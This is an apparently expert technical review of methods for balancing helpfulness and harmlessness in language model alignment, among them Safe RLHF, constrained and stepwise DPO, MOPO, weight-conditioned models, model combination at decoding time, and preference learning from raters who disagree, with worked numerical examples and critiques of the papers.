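Safe RLHF ran three rounds of this constrained training on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, collecting new preference data each time and tightening the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, which they also found more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the new data and prompts from deliberate attacks on the model probably helped too.

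Comparing Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the multiplier. GPT-4 judged that weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and that weights of 1 and 2 still fell short of Safe RLHF. But this doesn't show that no fixed weight would work, because the grid has nothing between 2 and 5, and Safe RLHF's changing multiplier also takes the model along a different path during training.

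The procedure has practical drawbacks. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points to the memory and compute needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), warns that multiplier methods often oscillate or enforce their limits only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit.

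### Finding the multiplier without reinforcement learning

The most direct DPO version is constrained DPO, the method in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that it applies DPO repeatedly and still updates the multiplier, using gradient descent.

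*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the repetition by computing the multiplier first. This is possible because the formula for the optimal model also gives the best achievable value of the objective for any λ, without training anything:

D(λ) = average over prompts of β log E_ref[exp((r₁ + λr₂)/β)] − λb

E_ref is an average over responses from the reference model. D is a convex function, and its minimum is at the right multiplier. For the example pair,

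D(λ) = log(½e + ½e^(4λ)) − 3λ

Its slope is 4 × (B's share) − 3, which is zero when B's share is 75%. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model once, score them, find λ numerically and then run a single alignment on r₁ + λr₂.

The exponential is the weak point because it can let a handful of samples determine the estimate. At beta = 0.1, a response whose combined reward is higher by 1 counts 22,000 times as much in the average. If the reference model rarely produces acceptable responses, the samples may contain none. The paper acknowledges that reward and safety models are imperfect, and leaves experiments with several limits to future work.

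Wachi and colleagues propose a different shortcut called SACPO, which trains on one objective at a time:

1. Run DPO on the helpfulness labels.
2. Run DPO on the harmlessness labels, with the model from step 1 as the reference model and β/λ in place of β.

The two-step method works because exp((r₁ + λr₂)/β) is the product of exp(r₁/β) and exp(λr₂/β), so training can apply the two rewards one after the other. On the example pair, step 1 puts A ahead by 1. Step 2 moves the lead by 4λ towards B, so with λ = 0.52, A's lead becomes −1.10, which gives B a 75% probability. In theory the order of the steps doesn't matter. The two datasets don't need to share prompts, and either step can use KTO instead of DPO if its data isn't paired.

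SACPO thus reaches the optimum of a weighted sum of rewards using only preference labels, which loss weighting can't do. The loss in step 2 is the MODPO loss with the first model's implicit reward as the margin. SACPO also shares MODPO's difficulty with one-sided labels, which could push B well past 75%.

The derivation assumes that the developer already knows λ. Wachi and colleagues prove an upper bound on it, provided some model meets the limit by a margin. In the example, a model that always writes B meets the limit by a margin of 1, and the bound is 0.81. The bound narrows the search, but the developer still has to try values and check the results. They also offer a variant that adjusts the balance by merging models. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did.

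### Building the limit into the labels

SafeDPO (2025) and bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO, 2024) need no multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO as solving the safety-constrained problem with supervised learning. SafeDPO requires each response to be marked safe or unsafe. It reverses the preference label when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and it drops pairs in which both are unsafe. BFPO also combines helpfulness labels and safety marks into one ranking, which it fits with a single supervised loss.

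If annotators mark A unsafe and B safe, both methods train the model towards B, however helpful A is. This is closer than a limit on the average to Dai and colleagues' original aim of making every response safe. But the developer can't choose a tolerable average, and the reversed label is the same whether the unsafe response is borderline or dangerous.

### MOPO and its moving limits

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents MOPO, which sets limits on win rates. The win rate for an objective is how often the model's response would beat one from a fixed comparison model on that objective. MOPO maximises the win rate for a primary objective and requires the win rate for each of the others to stay above a threshold. It needs only response pairs with a label for each objective, and no reward models.

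Suppose the comparison model writes A and B equally often, and comparing a response with itself counts as a tie. B's win rate on harmlessness is then 74% and A's is 26%, so a threshold of 62% requires the trained model to write B at least three quarters of the time. MOPO can therefore set the same limit as before on this pair.

The difference appears across many prompts. When a multiplier acts on rewards, a harmlessness gap of 4 moves the model four times as far as a gap of 1. With win rates, it moves the model only 2.1 times as far, because the probability of winning levels off as the gap grows. MOPO can meet its threshold overall, but it does less to concentrate the extra caution on the prompts with the worst potential harm.

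Training repeats three steps:

1. Give each response in the dataset an importance weight that grows with its win rate on the primary objective plus λ times its win rates on the others.
2. Raise the multiplier of any objective below its threshold, and lower the rest.
3. Train the language model to imitate the responses in proportion to their importance weights.

Win rates estimated from a finite dataset are uncertain, so Agnihotri and colleagues want step 2 to use a pessimistic estimate, the lowest value under small reweightings of the data. However, the printed formula for the practical algorithm has a positive exponent where the derivation has a negative one, so it gives the highest value. If the code follows the printed formula, step 2 uses an optimistic estimate.

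For a developer with a specific limit, a larger problem is how the thresholds are set. Agnihotri and colleagues say that exact values are unknown in practice, so every 500 steps they set each threshold to 99.95% of what an earlier version of the model achieved and make that version the new reference model. This rule is meant to improve the primary objective with almost no loss on the others. Over 10,000 steps, 20 such resets allow a total loss of about 1%. The rule is a sensible default, but it doesn't keep harm below a level the developer chooses. In one experiment they did set explicit limits on response length, and the mean length stayed within the required range.

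In the main experiments, separate reward models scored responses to prompts from a dataset of assistant conversations. This table gives normalised helpfulness and harmlessness scores, averaged over five runs. PARM steers a model during generation using weights supplied by the user. The figures for PARM and MODPO are from their best weights.

| Model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
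| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

MOPO has the best results on four of the five models, though several of its leads over PARM are within the variation between runs. With humour as a third objective, MOPO on Zephyr scored higher than PARM for helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17) but lower for harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23), so neither was clearly better. On phi-1.5, PARM scored higher on all three objectives.

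I would put little weight on the comparison with MODPO. The paper lists settings for a PPO reinforcement learning step in MODPO, but MODPO has no such step, so it is unclear what the baseline was. The responses were also only 64 tokens long, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers were built on GPT-2.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

For average rewards, and a model that can represent any distribution over responses, weights can reach the full Pareto front, just as limits can. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that any method trained on a single combination of rewards fails to recover the full front, which would be a strong reason to prefer limits, but their claim is wrong in this setting.

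If a model gives every response the mean of its probabilities under two other models, its average reward on each objective is the mean of theirs. Mixing the two models in any other proportion averages their rewards in that proportion, so the attainable average rewards form a convex set, which has no dents in its edge. At every point on that edge, a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives a set of weights for which the point is optimal. Every Pareto-optimal model therefore maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

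Without a KL penalty, the averages for the example pair lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 4). At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, all mixtures of A and B tie, and at any other weights the best model always writes A or always writes B, so no choice of weights makes 75% B the only optimum. Wachi and colleagues warn against fixing the multiplier for a constrained problem, an error known as the "scalarization fallacy". The KL penalty removes the ties by leaving exactly one optimum for each λ, and the table for the example pair shows that this optimum moves smoothly as λ changes.

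Agnihotri and colleagues support their claim with a toy problem that shows why it matters whether a model can vary its answers. In one version, with a prompt of x = 0, a response is a number y between 0 and 1, and its rewards are y² and −log(1 + y). A model that always answers 0.5 earns 0.25 and −0.41. No weighted sum of the rewards selects 0.5, because the best single answer is 0 or 1 whatever the weights. But a model that answers 0 three quarters of the time and 1 otherwise averages 0.25 and −0.17, which matches the first reward and improves the second. So once the model can vary its answers, the point that the weighted sum misses is not on the Pareto front.

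The paper also proves that existing methods that merge the parameters of separately trained models, or combine their outputs, are suboptimal. It lists MODPO among the merging methods, but MODPO trains on the weighted sum directly, so the proofs don't apply to it.

The claim can hold for real networks because they have limited parameters. A network may be able to represent two models separately but not their mixture, and then it may be able to attain some trade-offs that no choice of weights would produce. A developer could match or improve on those trade-offs on average by training two models and picking one at random for each prompt, but would have to run both.

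Weighted sums and limits on averages can both fail when a developer needs every response to be reasonably good on each objective. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer wants the third, but no weighted sum favours it, because an equal mixture of the other two averages (0.5, 0.5), even though every response in that mixture is either useless or harmful. Requiring harmlessness to average at least 0.4 doesn't fix this, because a mixture with 60% of the first response and 40% of the second meets the limit and is more helpful than the third. The developer needs a non-linear score for each response, such as the lower of its two scores, which regression on reward gaps can use directly. Goals that protect the worst-off group of users are also non-linear.

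### Checking the limit on the model's own responses

Safe RLHF scores the current model's responses and adjusts λ when their average score drifts from the limit. An offline method only has scores and labels for responses collected beforehand, so it can't measure whether the trained model stays within the limit. It relies on training to reach the calculated optimum.

That can go wrong even if the scores are perfect, because training on fixed responses may shift probability to a response outside the data. If half the probability goes to a response with a harmlessness score of 0, the average is 1.5 instead of 3, even with A and B in the right ratio. MOPO's imitation step discourages such a shift, but it doesn't measure the result either.

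The developer therefore has to sample responses from the finished model and score them before relying on the limit. If the average score is too low, the developer raises λ and trains again. With SACPO, this means repeating only the harmlessness step.

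## Changing the weights after training

With every method so far, changing the weights or the multiplier requires training another model. Two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 allow 11 weightings, three objectives allow 66, and five allow 1,001. Zhou and colleagues needed 4 GPU hours to train one MODPO model on their safety task. At that rate, 11 models would take 44 GPU hours and 66 would take 264. The developer would then have to store and run all of them.

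Ordinary alignment aims at one fixed preference, but a model's behaviour can instead change systematically with the preferences a user states, which *One Model for All* (2026) calls controllability. A developer can achieve this by training one model that takes the weights on the objectives as an input, or by training one model per objective and combining them afterwards.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

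The simplest way to give a language model the weights is to put them in the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, do this with a method called MO-ODPO. "Online" means that the training pairs come from the model itself as it trains. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw random weights, rounded to one decimal place, and write them in front of the prompt (for example, helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3).
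2. Sample two responses from the current model.
3. Score both responses with one reward model per objective. The reward models see the prompt without the weights.
4. Add up each response's scores using the weights, and mark the response with the higher total as the winner.
5. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss on this pair.

With MO-ODPO, a user changes the trade-off between objectives after training by editing the weights in the prompt. The method keeps RLHF's reward models and fresh samples, and takes only the loss from DPO. Because the reward models can be trained on separate datasets, no response needs labels for every objective.

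The loss depends only on which of the two totals is higher. In the example pair, B has the higher total at a helpfulness weight of 0.7, and A does at 0.9. In both cases, training keeps raising the winner's probability relative to the other response's, with no natural stopping point. RLHF's optimum would give A 38% of the two responses' combined probability at 0.7 and 62% at 0.9. The winner changes at different weights for different prompts, so the model's average behaviour can still change gradually.

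Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. On summaries of Reddit posts, they were overall quality and factual consistency with the post. The baselines had similar compute budgets:

- reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt;
- Rewards-in-Context, which writes target rewards in the prompt and trains by imitation;
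- rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of models trained on one objective each;
- a soup of online DPO models.

MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than all of these except the DPO soup. The soup reached higher scores on each single objective but had worse trade-offs in between.

Those fronts use the same reward models as training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. A method won a comparison only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'. Its lead was smallest over reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the prompt rather than the DPO loss.

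With two objectives, rounding the weights to one decimal place leaves 11 weightings, and Gupta and colleagues used the same 11 for training and testing. A model trained this way may handle weights such as 0.85 and 0.15 sensibly, but their experiments provide no evidence about weightings missing from training.

### Which weightings to train on

MO-ODPO draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. When the concentration parameter α is 1, all weightings are equally likely. Lower values favour very uneven weights, and higher values favour nearly equal ones.

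The choice of α can determine whether training works. On the dialogue data, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summaries, a high α produced a model that gave much the same trade-off whatever trade-off the prompt specified. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, adjust the distribution of weightings during training instead of fixing it beforehand. Their method, MAESTRO, uses PPO rather than DPO. It starts with all weightings equally likely and alternates two steps. The first samples weightings, scores the current model's responses and makes the weightings with the lowest weighted scores more likely. The second trains the model on weightings sampled from the updated distribution. The prompt states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless,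 20% helpful", and then describes each objective.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed distributions. An α of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, while MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. The next table gives their results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 7B. Hypervolume is the volume of score space between the front and a fixed point with poor scores, so higher is better. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it does worst. Bone Soups averages the parameters of models trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea feeds the weights into the network's adapter layers.

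| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Reward at worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, 11 models | 101.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO takes about as long to train as a single RLHF model. Lee and colleagues also report that its front matches or exceeds that of the 11 separate models. In principle, a shared model can't beat a dedicated one at the weighting the dedicated model was trained for, because the dedicated model could learn the same responses. Where MAESTRO is ahead, the separate models presumably hadn't reached their optimum.

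The rule for choosing weightings also has a flaw, because a low score can mean that the trade-off is hard rather than that the model needs more training on it. When two objectives conflict, the best achievable score is lower for mixed weights. If the only good responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perfect model scores 1 at either extreme but 0.5 at equal weights. Telling a hard trade-off from a lack of training would require knowing the best possible score at each weighting.

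Models trained with MAESTRO can partly follow instructions about objectives they weren't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, asking for humour and helpfulness. They also asked a model trained on humour and helpfulness for harmlessness and helpfulness. The trained models covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the starting model did with the same prompts.

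The paper's most important result for someone considering MO-ODPO may be that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its success on Llama 2 7B. They wrote their own version and searched over learning rates, α and β, but the model gave nearly the same trade-off at every weighting. More training moved the front outwards slightly but did not widen it. They attribute the failure to their setup, not the method, because they trained only small low-rank adapters (LoRA), whereas Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of what Lee and colleagues describe as a larger model. Size may not be the whole explanation, because MO-ODPO also worked on the smaller of the two PaLM 2 models. Those models had already learned to follow general instructions, which could have helped them respond to the weights. A developer should check early in training that different weights produce different responses.

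### COS-DPO trains on existing labels

MO-ODPO and MAESTRO both need reward models, but *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), first called HyperDPO, trains a weight-conditioned model on preference labels alone. Each step draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, gives them to the model and minimises the sum of the DPO losses under those weights. The language model receives the weights through eight trainable vectors rather than as text. Two small networks turn the weights into a mask over these vectors, and the model treats the masked vectors as extra tokens at the start of the prompt.

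COS-DPO is loss weighting with adjustable weights, so at any given weights it has the same optimum as loss weighting. On the example pair, its model switches from B to A at a helpfulness weight of 0.5 with one label per objective, and at 0.68 with enough labels to estimate the preference probabilities accurately. Multi-objective RLHF switches at 0.80. At a weight of 0.75, a user therefore gets A instead of the correct response, B, even from a COS-DPO model that fully minimizes its training loss.

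Ren and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with DPO soups and with loss weighting, which used a separate model for each of 11 weightings. The last row of the table follows from the definition of the DPO loss and is not one of their results.

| | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
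|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
| DPO soups | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |
| Untrained reference model | 0.166 | 0 | 0.166 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues computed these hypervolumes from the DPO losses on the two objectives, with a loss of 1.1 on each as the reference point. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so every loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the untrained model alone has a hypervolume of (1.1 − 0.693)² = 0.166. On Alpaca-7B, COS-DPO and loss weighting barely exceed this, and DPO soups falls below it. COS-DPO does save time, since one run takes about as long as one loss-weighted run, but the quality results for the larger model are weak. The comparison also included no helpfulness or harmlessness scores for newly generated responses.

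COS-DPO's results were stronger on a search-ranking task with five objectives and much smaller networks. Its hypervolume was 0.0020, compared with 0.0016 for loss weighting and 0.0013 for MODPO, and it took less than a third as long as either. MODPO also trained unstably in a test with GPT-2. Ren and colleagues attribute this to MODPO dividing by a weight close to zero, but say their way of feeding extra vectors to the model may also have interfered.

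COS-DPO also lets a developer change beta after training. If a model is optimal at beta, then a model with

log π_new = (1 − 1/c) log π_ref + (1/c) log π + constant

is optimal at c times beta. Doubling beta halves every lead, so a lead of 1.10 for A on the example pair becomes 0.55. The identity holds for whole responses and requires running the reference model alongside the trained one. Ren and colleagues checked it only on the ranking task. They also trained a version that takes a separate beta for each objective as an input, again only for ranking.

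### Asking for a score instead of a weight

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to hit target scores stated in the prompt, such as 5 out of 5 for harmlessness, while doing as well as possible on every other objective. The model first learns to imitate responses whose prompts include the scores those responses received. It is then trained with DPO on pairs whose winner depends on the targets. The winner is the response with the higher weighted total, in which an objective without a target contributes its score and an objective with a target contributes minus the distance between its score and the target.

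Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, response B scores 3 and 5, and both objectives have a weight of 0.5. If the prompt specifies a harmlessness score of 5, A's total is 0 and B's is 1.5, so B is preferred. If it specifies 1, A's total is 2 and B's is −0.5, so the model is trained on the opposite preference for the same pair.

The method favors responses that match the target scores rather than exceed them. If two responses are equally helpful and the prompt sets a harmlessness target of 1, the method ranks the more harmful one higher, even though the extra harm benefits nobody. It also needs scores for every objective on the same responses, which teams with separate helpfulness and safety datasets don't have.

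Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 120,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraSafety, a new set of 3,000 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10 on separate benchmarks for each objective. Curry-DPO, another DPO variant, was the best of the baselines trained on the same data.

| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
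|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best request for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline average of 7.69 takes each score from a different request, and no single request beats Curry-DPO's average. It is a fair estimate only for a system that knows whether each prompt calls for help, honesty or caution, and in this evaluation that knowledge came from the benchmarks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a single request can't balance the objectives in every situation. Changing the request does give strong control, moving harmlessness from 3.37 to 7.30.

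### Multiplying single-objective models

The other approach is to train one DPO model per objective and apply the weights later. For two objectives with the same reference model and beta, the optimal models satisfy

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r₁/β) and π₂ ∝ π_ref · exp(r₂/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". Raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply:

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref^(w₁+w₂) · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

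The weights add up to 1, so the right side is RLHF's optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. The ideal combined model is therefore the product of the single models, each raised to its weight, and computing it doesn't require knowing the rewards.

On the example pair, the helpfulness model gives A 73.1% and the harmlessness model gives it 1.8%. The products are

- for A: 0.731^0.75 × 0.018^0.25 = 0.290
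- for B: 0.269^0.75 × 0.982^0.25 = 0.372

After rescaling, A gets 43.8% and B gets 56.2%, the same as multi-objective RLHF. Averaging the probabilities would give A 55.3%, as does loss weighting with many labels. The harmlessness model has a weight of one quarter, so in an average it can remove at most that share of a response's probability, while in a product a model can nearly rule out a response by giving it a probability close to zero.

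The result depends on each model having learned the right gap between A and B. If the harmlessness labels all favour B, DPO keeps widening B's lead. A lead of 8 instead of 4 would raise B's combined lead from 0.25 to 1.25. The models should also be trained with the same beta. A harmlessness model trained with a beta of 2 would put B ahead by only 2, and the combination, with the same powers, would favour A by 0.25.

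### Combining the models one token at a time

Computing the product for every possible response is infeasible, so *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it one token at a time. Its method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), multiplies each model's log-probability for every possible next token by that model's weight, adds the results across models and picks the token with the highest total. It then passes the extended text back to all the models.

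This is an approximation because the models may assign the same probabilities to the next token but different probabilities to what follows. Suppose a response can begin with either of two words, and both models assign each word a 50% probability. After the first word, the helpfulness model writes one ending 99% of the time and the harmlessness model writes a different ending 99% of the time. After the second word, both models write the same ending. With equal weights, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives the first word only a 17% chance, because every ending that follows it is unlikely under one of the models. Multiplying next-token probabilities gives it a 50% chance, because the models' probabilities differ only for later tokens.

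Another difference is that MOD always chooses the highest total. If A and B were single words, MOD would choose B every time at a helpfulness weight just below 0.80 and A every time just above it. Sampling the word from the rescaled product would restore the 44% and 56%. Shi and colleagues justify picking a single best response by changing the goal to finding the most likely response under the reference model among those whose combined reward passes a threshold. They acknowledge that MOD doesn't define a distribution to sample from, so they couldn't measure its divergence from the reference model.

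MOD still worked well in experiments that mostly used Llama 2 7B models trained with PPO. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's. On summaries, its Pareto front was generally better than multi-objective RLHF's, but it did worse when balancing harmlessness against humour.

An experiment on BeaverTails is more relevant here because it combined two DPO models, one trained on helpfulness labels and the other on safety labels. MOD generally performed better than parameter averaging and slightly worse than MODPO, which trained a separate model for each weighting.

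MOD matches the models' probabilities token by token, so they need the same tokenizer, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers. Their best combination cut toxic output to almost nothing on one benchmark and improved scores for coding, mathematics and reasoning by 7.9 to 33.3%. Because these models don't share a single reference model, the combination is not the RLHF optimum for any one starting point.

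### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded soups avoids running several models by averaging their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

DPO soups does the same with DPO models. The models must share the same architecture and starting point, because otherwise the same parameter can have a different role in each.

A soup can be seen as a further approximation to MOD. If training changed the parameters so little that a model's raw token scores (its logits) moved in proportion to those changes, averaging the parameters would average the logits, which is MOD's rule. With larger changes, the logits no longer move in proportion, because a network multiplies many parameters together.

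A model with two parameters can show the problem. Let A's lead on the example pair be the product of the two parameters, and let the reference model be (1, 0), which gives a lead of 0. The helpfulness model could learn (1, 1), for a lead of +1, and the harmlessness model could learn (2, −2), for a lead of −4. Both leads are correct. The weighted average of the two models' parameters is (1.25, 0.25), which gives A a lead of +0.31, so the soup picks A, whereas multi-objective RLHF picks B.

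Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal model need not be a weighted average of the models trained on single objectives, so trying different weights doesn't always help. The poor result for DPO soups on Alpaca-7B is consistent with this. Ren and colleagues report that some of the soups collapsed, although the single-objective models came from ordinary DPO training.

### Choosing between one model and several

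| Method | Models to train | Models run for each token | To change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, MODPO | one per weighting | one | train again |
| Weight-conditioned model | one | one | change the input |
| MOD | one per objective | all of them | change the multipliers |
| Rewarded soups, DPO soups | one per objective | one | average again |

MOD can need too much memory for small machines. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so three take about 42 GB. If the models differ only in low-rank adapters, the machine can store the shared parameters once, but it still has to compute every model's prediction for every token.

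Soups run as fast as a single model once the developer has averaged the parameters, which suits a product with three or four fixed settings. If each user has a different weighting, the server has to build or store many averages and can't easily answer those users together in one batch. A weight-conditioned model handles them all because it takes the weighting as part of its input.

Using a separate model for each objective is more convenient when the list of objectives changes. To add brevity to a MOD system with two objectives, a developer trains one DPO model on brevity labels and keeps the existing models unchanged. With a weight-conditioned model, the developer would have to retrain it with three weights, and MO-ODPO would also need a reward model for brevity. MAESTRO's transfer to new objectives suggests that changing the prompt might sometimes be enough, but a developer would need to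 test this before relying on it.

It is harder to judge how accurately each approach follows the weights. MOD applies the weights as exact numbers, while a conditioned model has to learn what a weight of 0.75 means, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the stated weights guide the result but don't guarantee it. But a conditioned model is trained on intermediate trade-offs, whereas MOD and soups combine models trained only at the extremes. The experiments with MO-ODPO, COS-DPO and MAESTRO all compare conditioning with parameter averaging, which is a rougher way to combine models than MOD. None of them includes MOD, so they don't show that one conditioned model beats a good combination of several.

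Combining models also helps with meeting a limit on average harmlessness. The optimum for a multiplier λ on harmlessness is proportional to π₁ · (π₂/π_ref)^λ, which gives A a lead of 1 − 4λ on the example pair. A developer can use these three models to generate responses at one value of λ, score their harmlessness, and adjust λ until the average meets the limit, without any training. If running three models takes too much compute for everyday use, the developer can train a single model at the λ that worked and check its responses against the same limit.

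## Preferences from groups of people who disagree

One rater can apply several criteria, such as helpfulness and brevity, to the same response. Labels also conflict because people want different things. One reader likes long summaries and another likes short ones, and clearer instructions to the raters wouldn't change that. A developer can treat each group's preferences as an objective, and most of the mathematics still applies, but the weights now determine how much each group's wishes count.

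The available data is different too. A developer who asks about helpfulness and harmlessness separately knows which question each label answers. When people disagree, the developer may have

- a group label for each rater, such as a country, which allows a separate dataset for each group;
- an identity number for each rater, which links one person's labels but doesn't show which raters think alike;
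- only anonymous pairs, with no record of who chose what.

### What anonymous labels measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority of users need that information to afford college.

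Let answer A omit the information and answer B include it. Suppose three quarters of users prefer A by 1 reward unit and one quarter prefer B by 4, as in the example pair. Pooling their labels has the same arithmetic as loss weighting, so the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one. A gets 55% of the probability, although B has the higher average reward.

With more than two responses, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can represent any scores. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the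 same order as ranking by observed win rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the same holds for DPO's implicit reward.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary noise. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because people disagree mostly about answers that mention the grant. *The Sign Estimator*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the general error as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

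The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. The first group's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response highest when that share is 4%. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

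To check how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated group rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

### Why a better loss can't recover the average

If everyone in a second population prefers A by 0.21, 55% of their anonymous labels favour A, the same share as in the population above. But the average reward favours B in the first population and A in the second. The two datasets are statistically identical, so no method can use these labels to identify the response with the higher average reward in both populations, however many labels the developer collects.

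Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for any two or more responses and two or more types of user. It assumes only that choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by, say, 100, and add indifferent people until the original members are 1% of the total. The average reward stays the same, but almost every label is a coin flip. Larger multiples bring the labels arbitrarily close to chance, whatever the average ranking is, so no fixed number of labels guarantees a better result than guessing.

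An explicit reward model has the same problem, because developers fit it to the same labels. Collecting numerical scores instead would help, because least-squares regression on the pooled scores converges to the average even when the raters are anonymous. But this assumes that a score of 4 means the same thing to different people, an assumption that comparisons were partly meant to avoid.

### Detecting disagreement

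Distributional preference learning, the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative log of the probability of each observed choice. Another version learns probabilities over a fixed grid of scores. A wide distribution suggests that people, or criteria, disagree about a response. On a single pair, many combinations of means and spreads fit equally well, so the method relies on patterns across many pairs, and the impossibility result still applies to the means.

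The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which half the comparisons judge helpfulness and half judge harmlessness, and didn't tell the model which was which. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected that information was missing.

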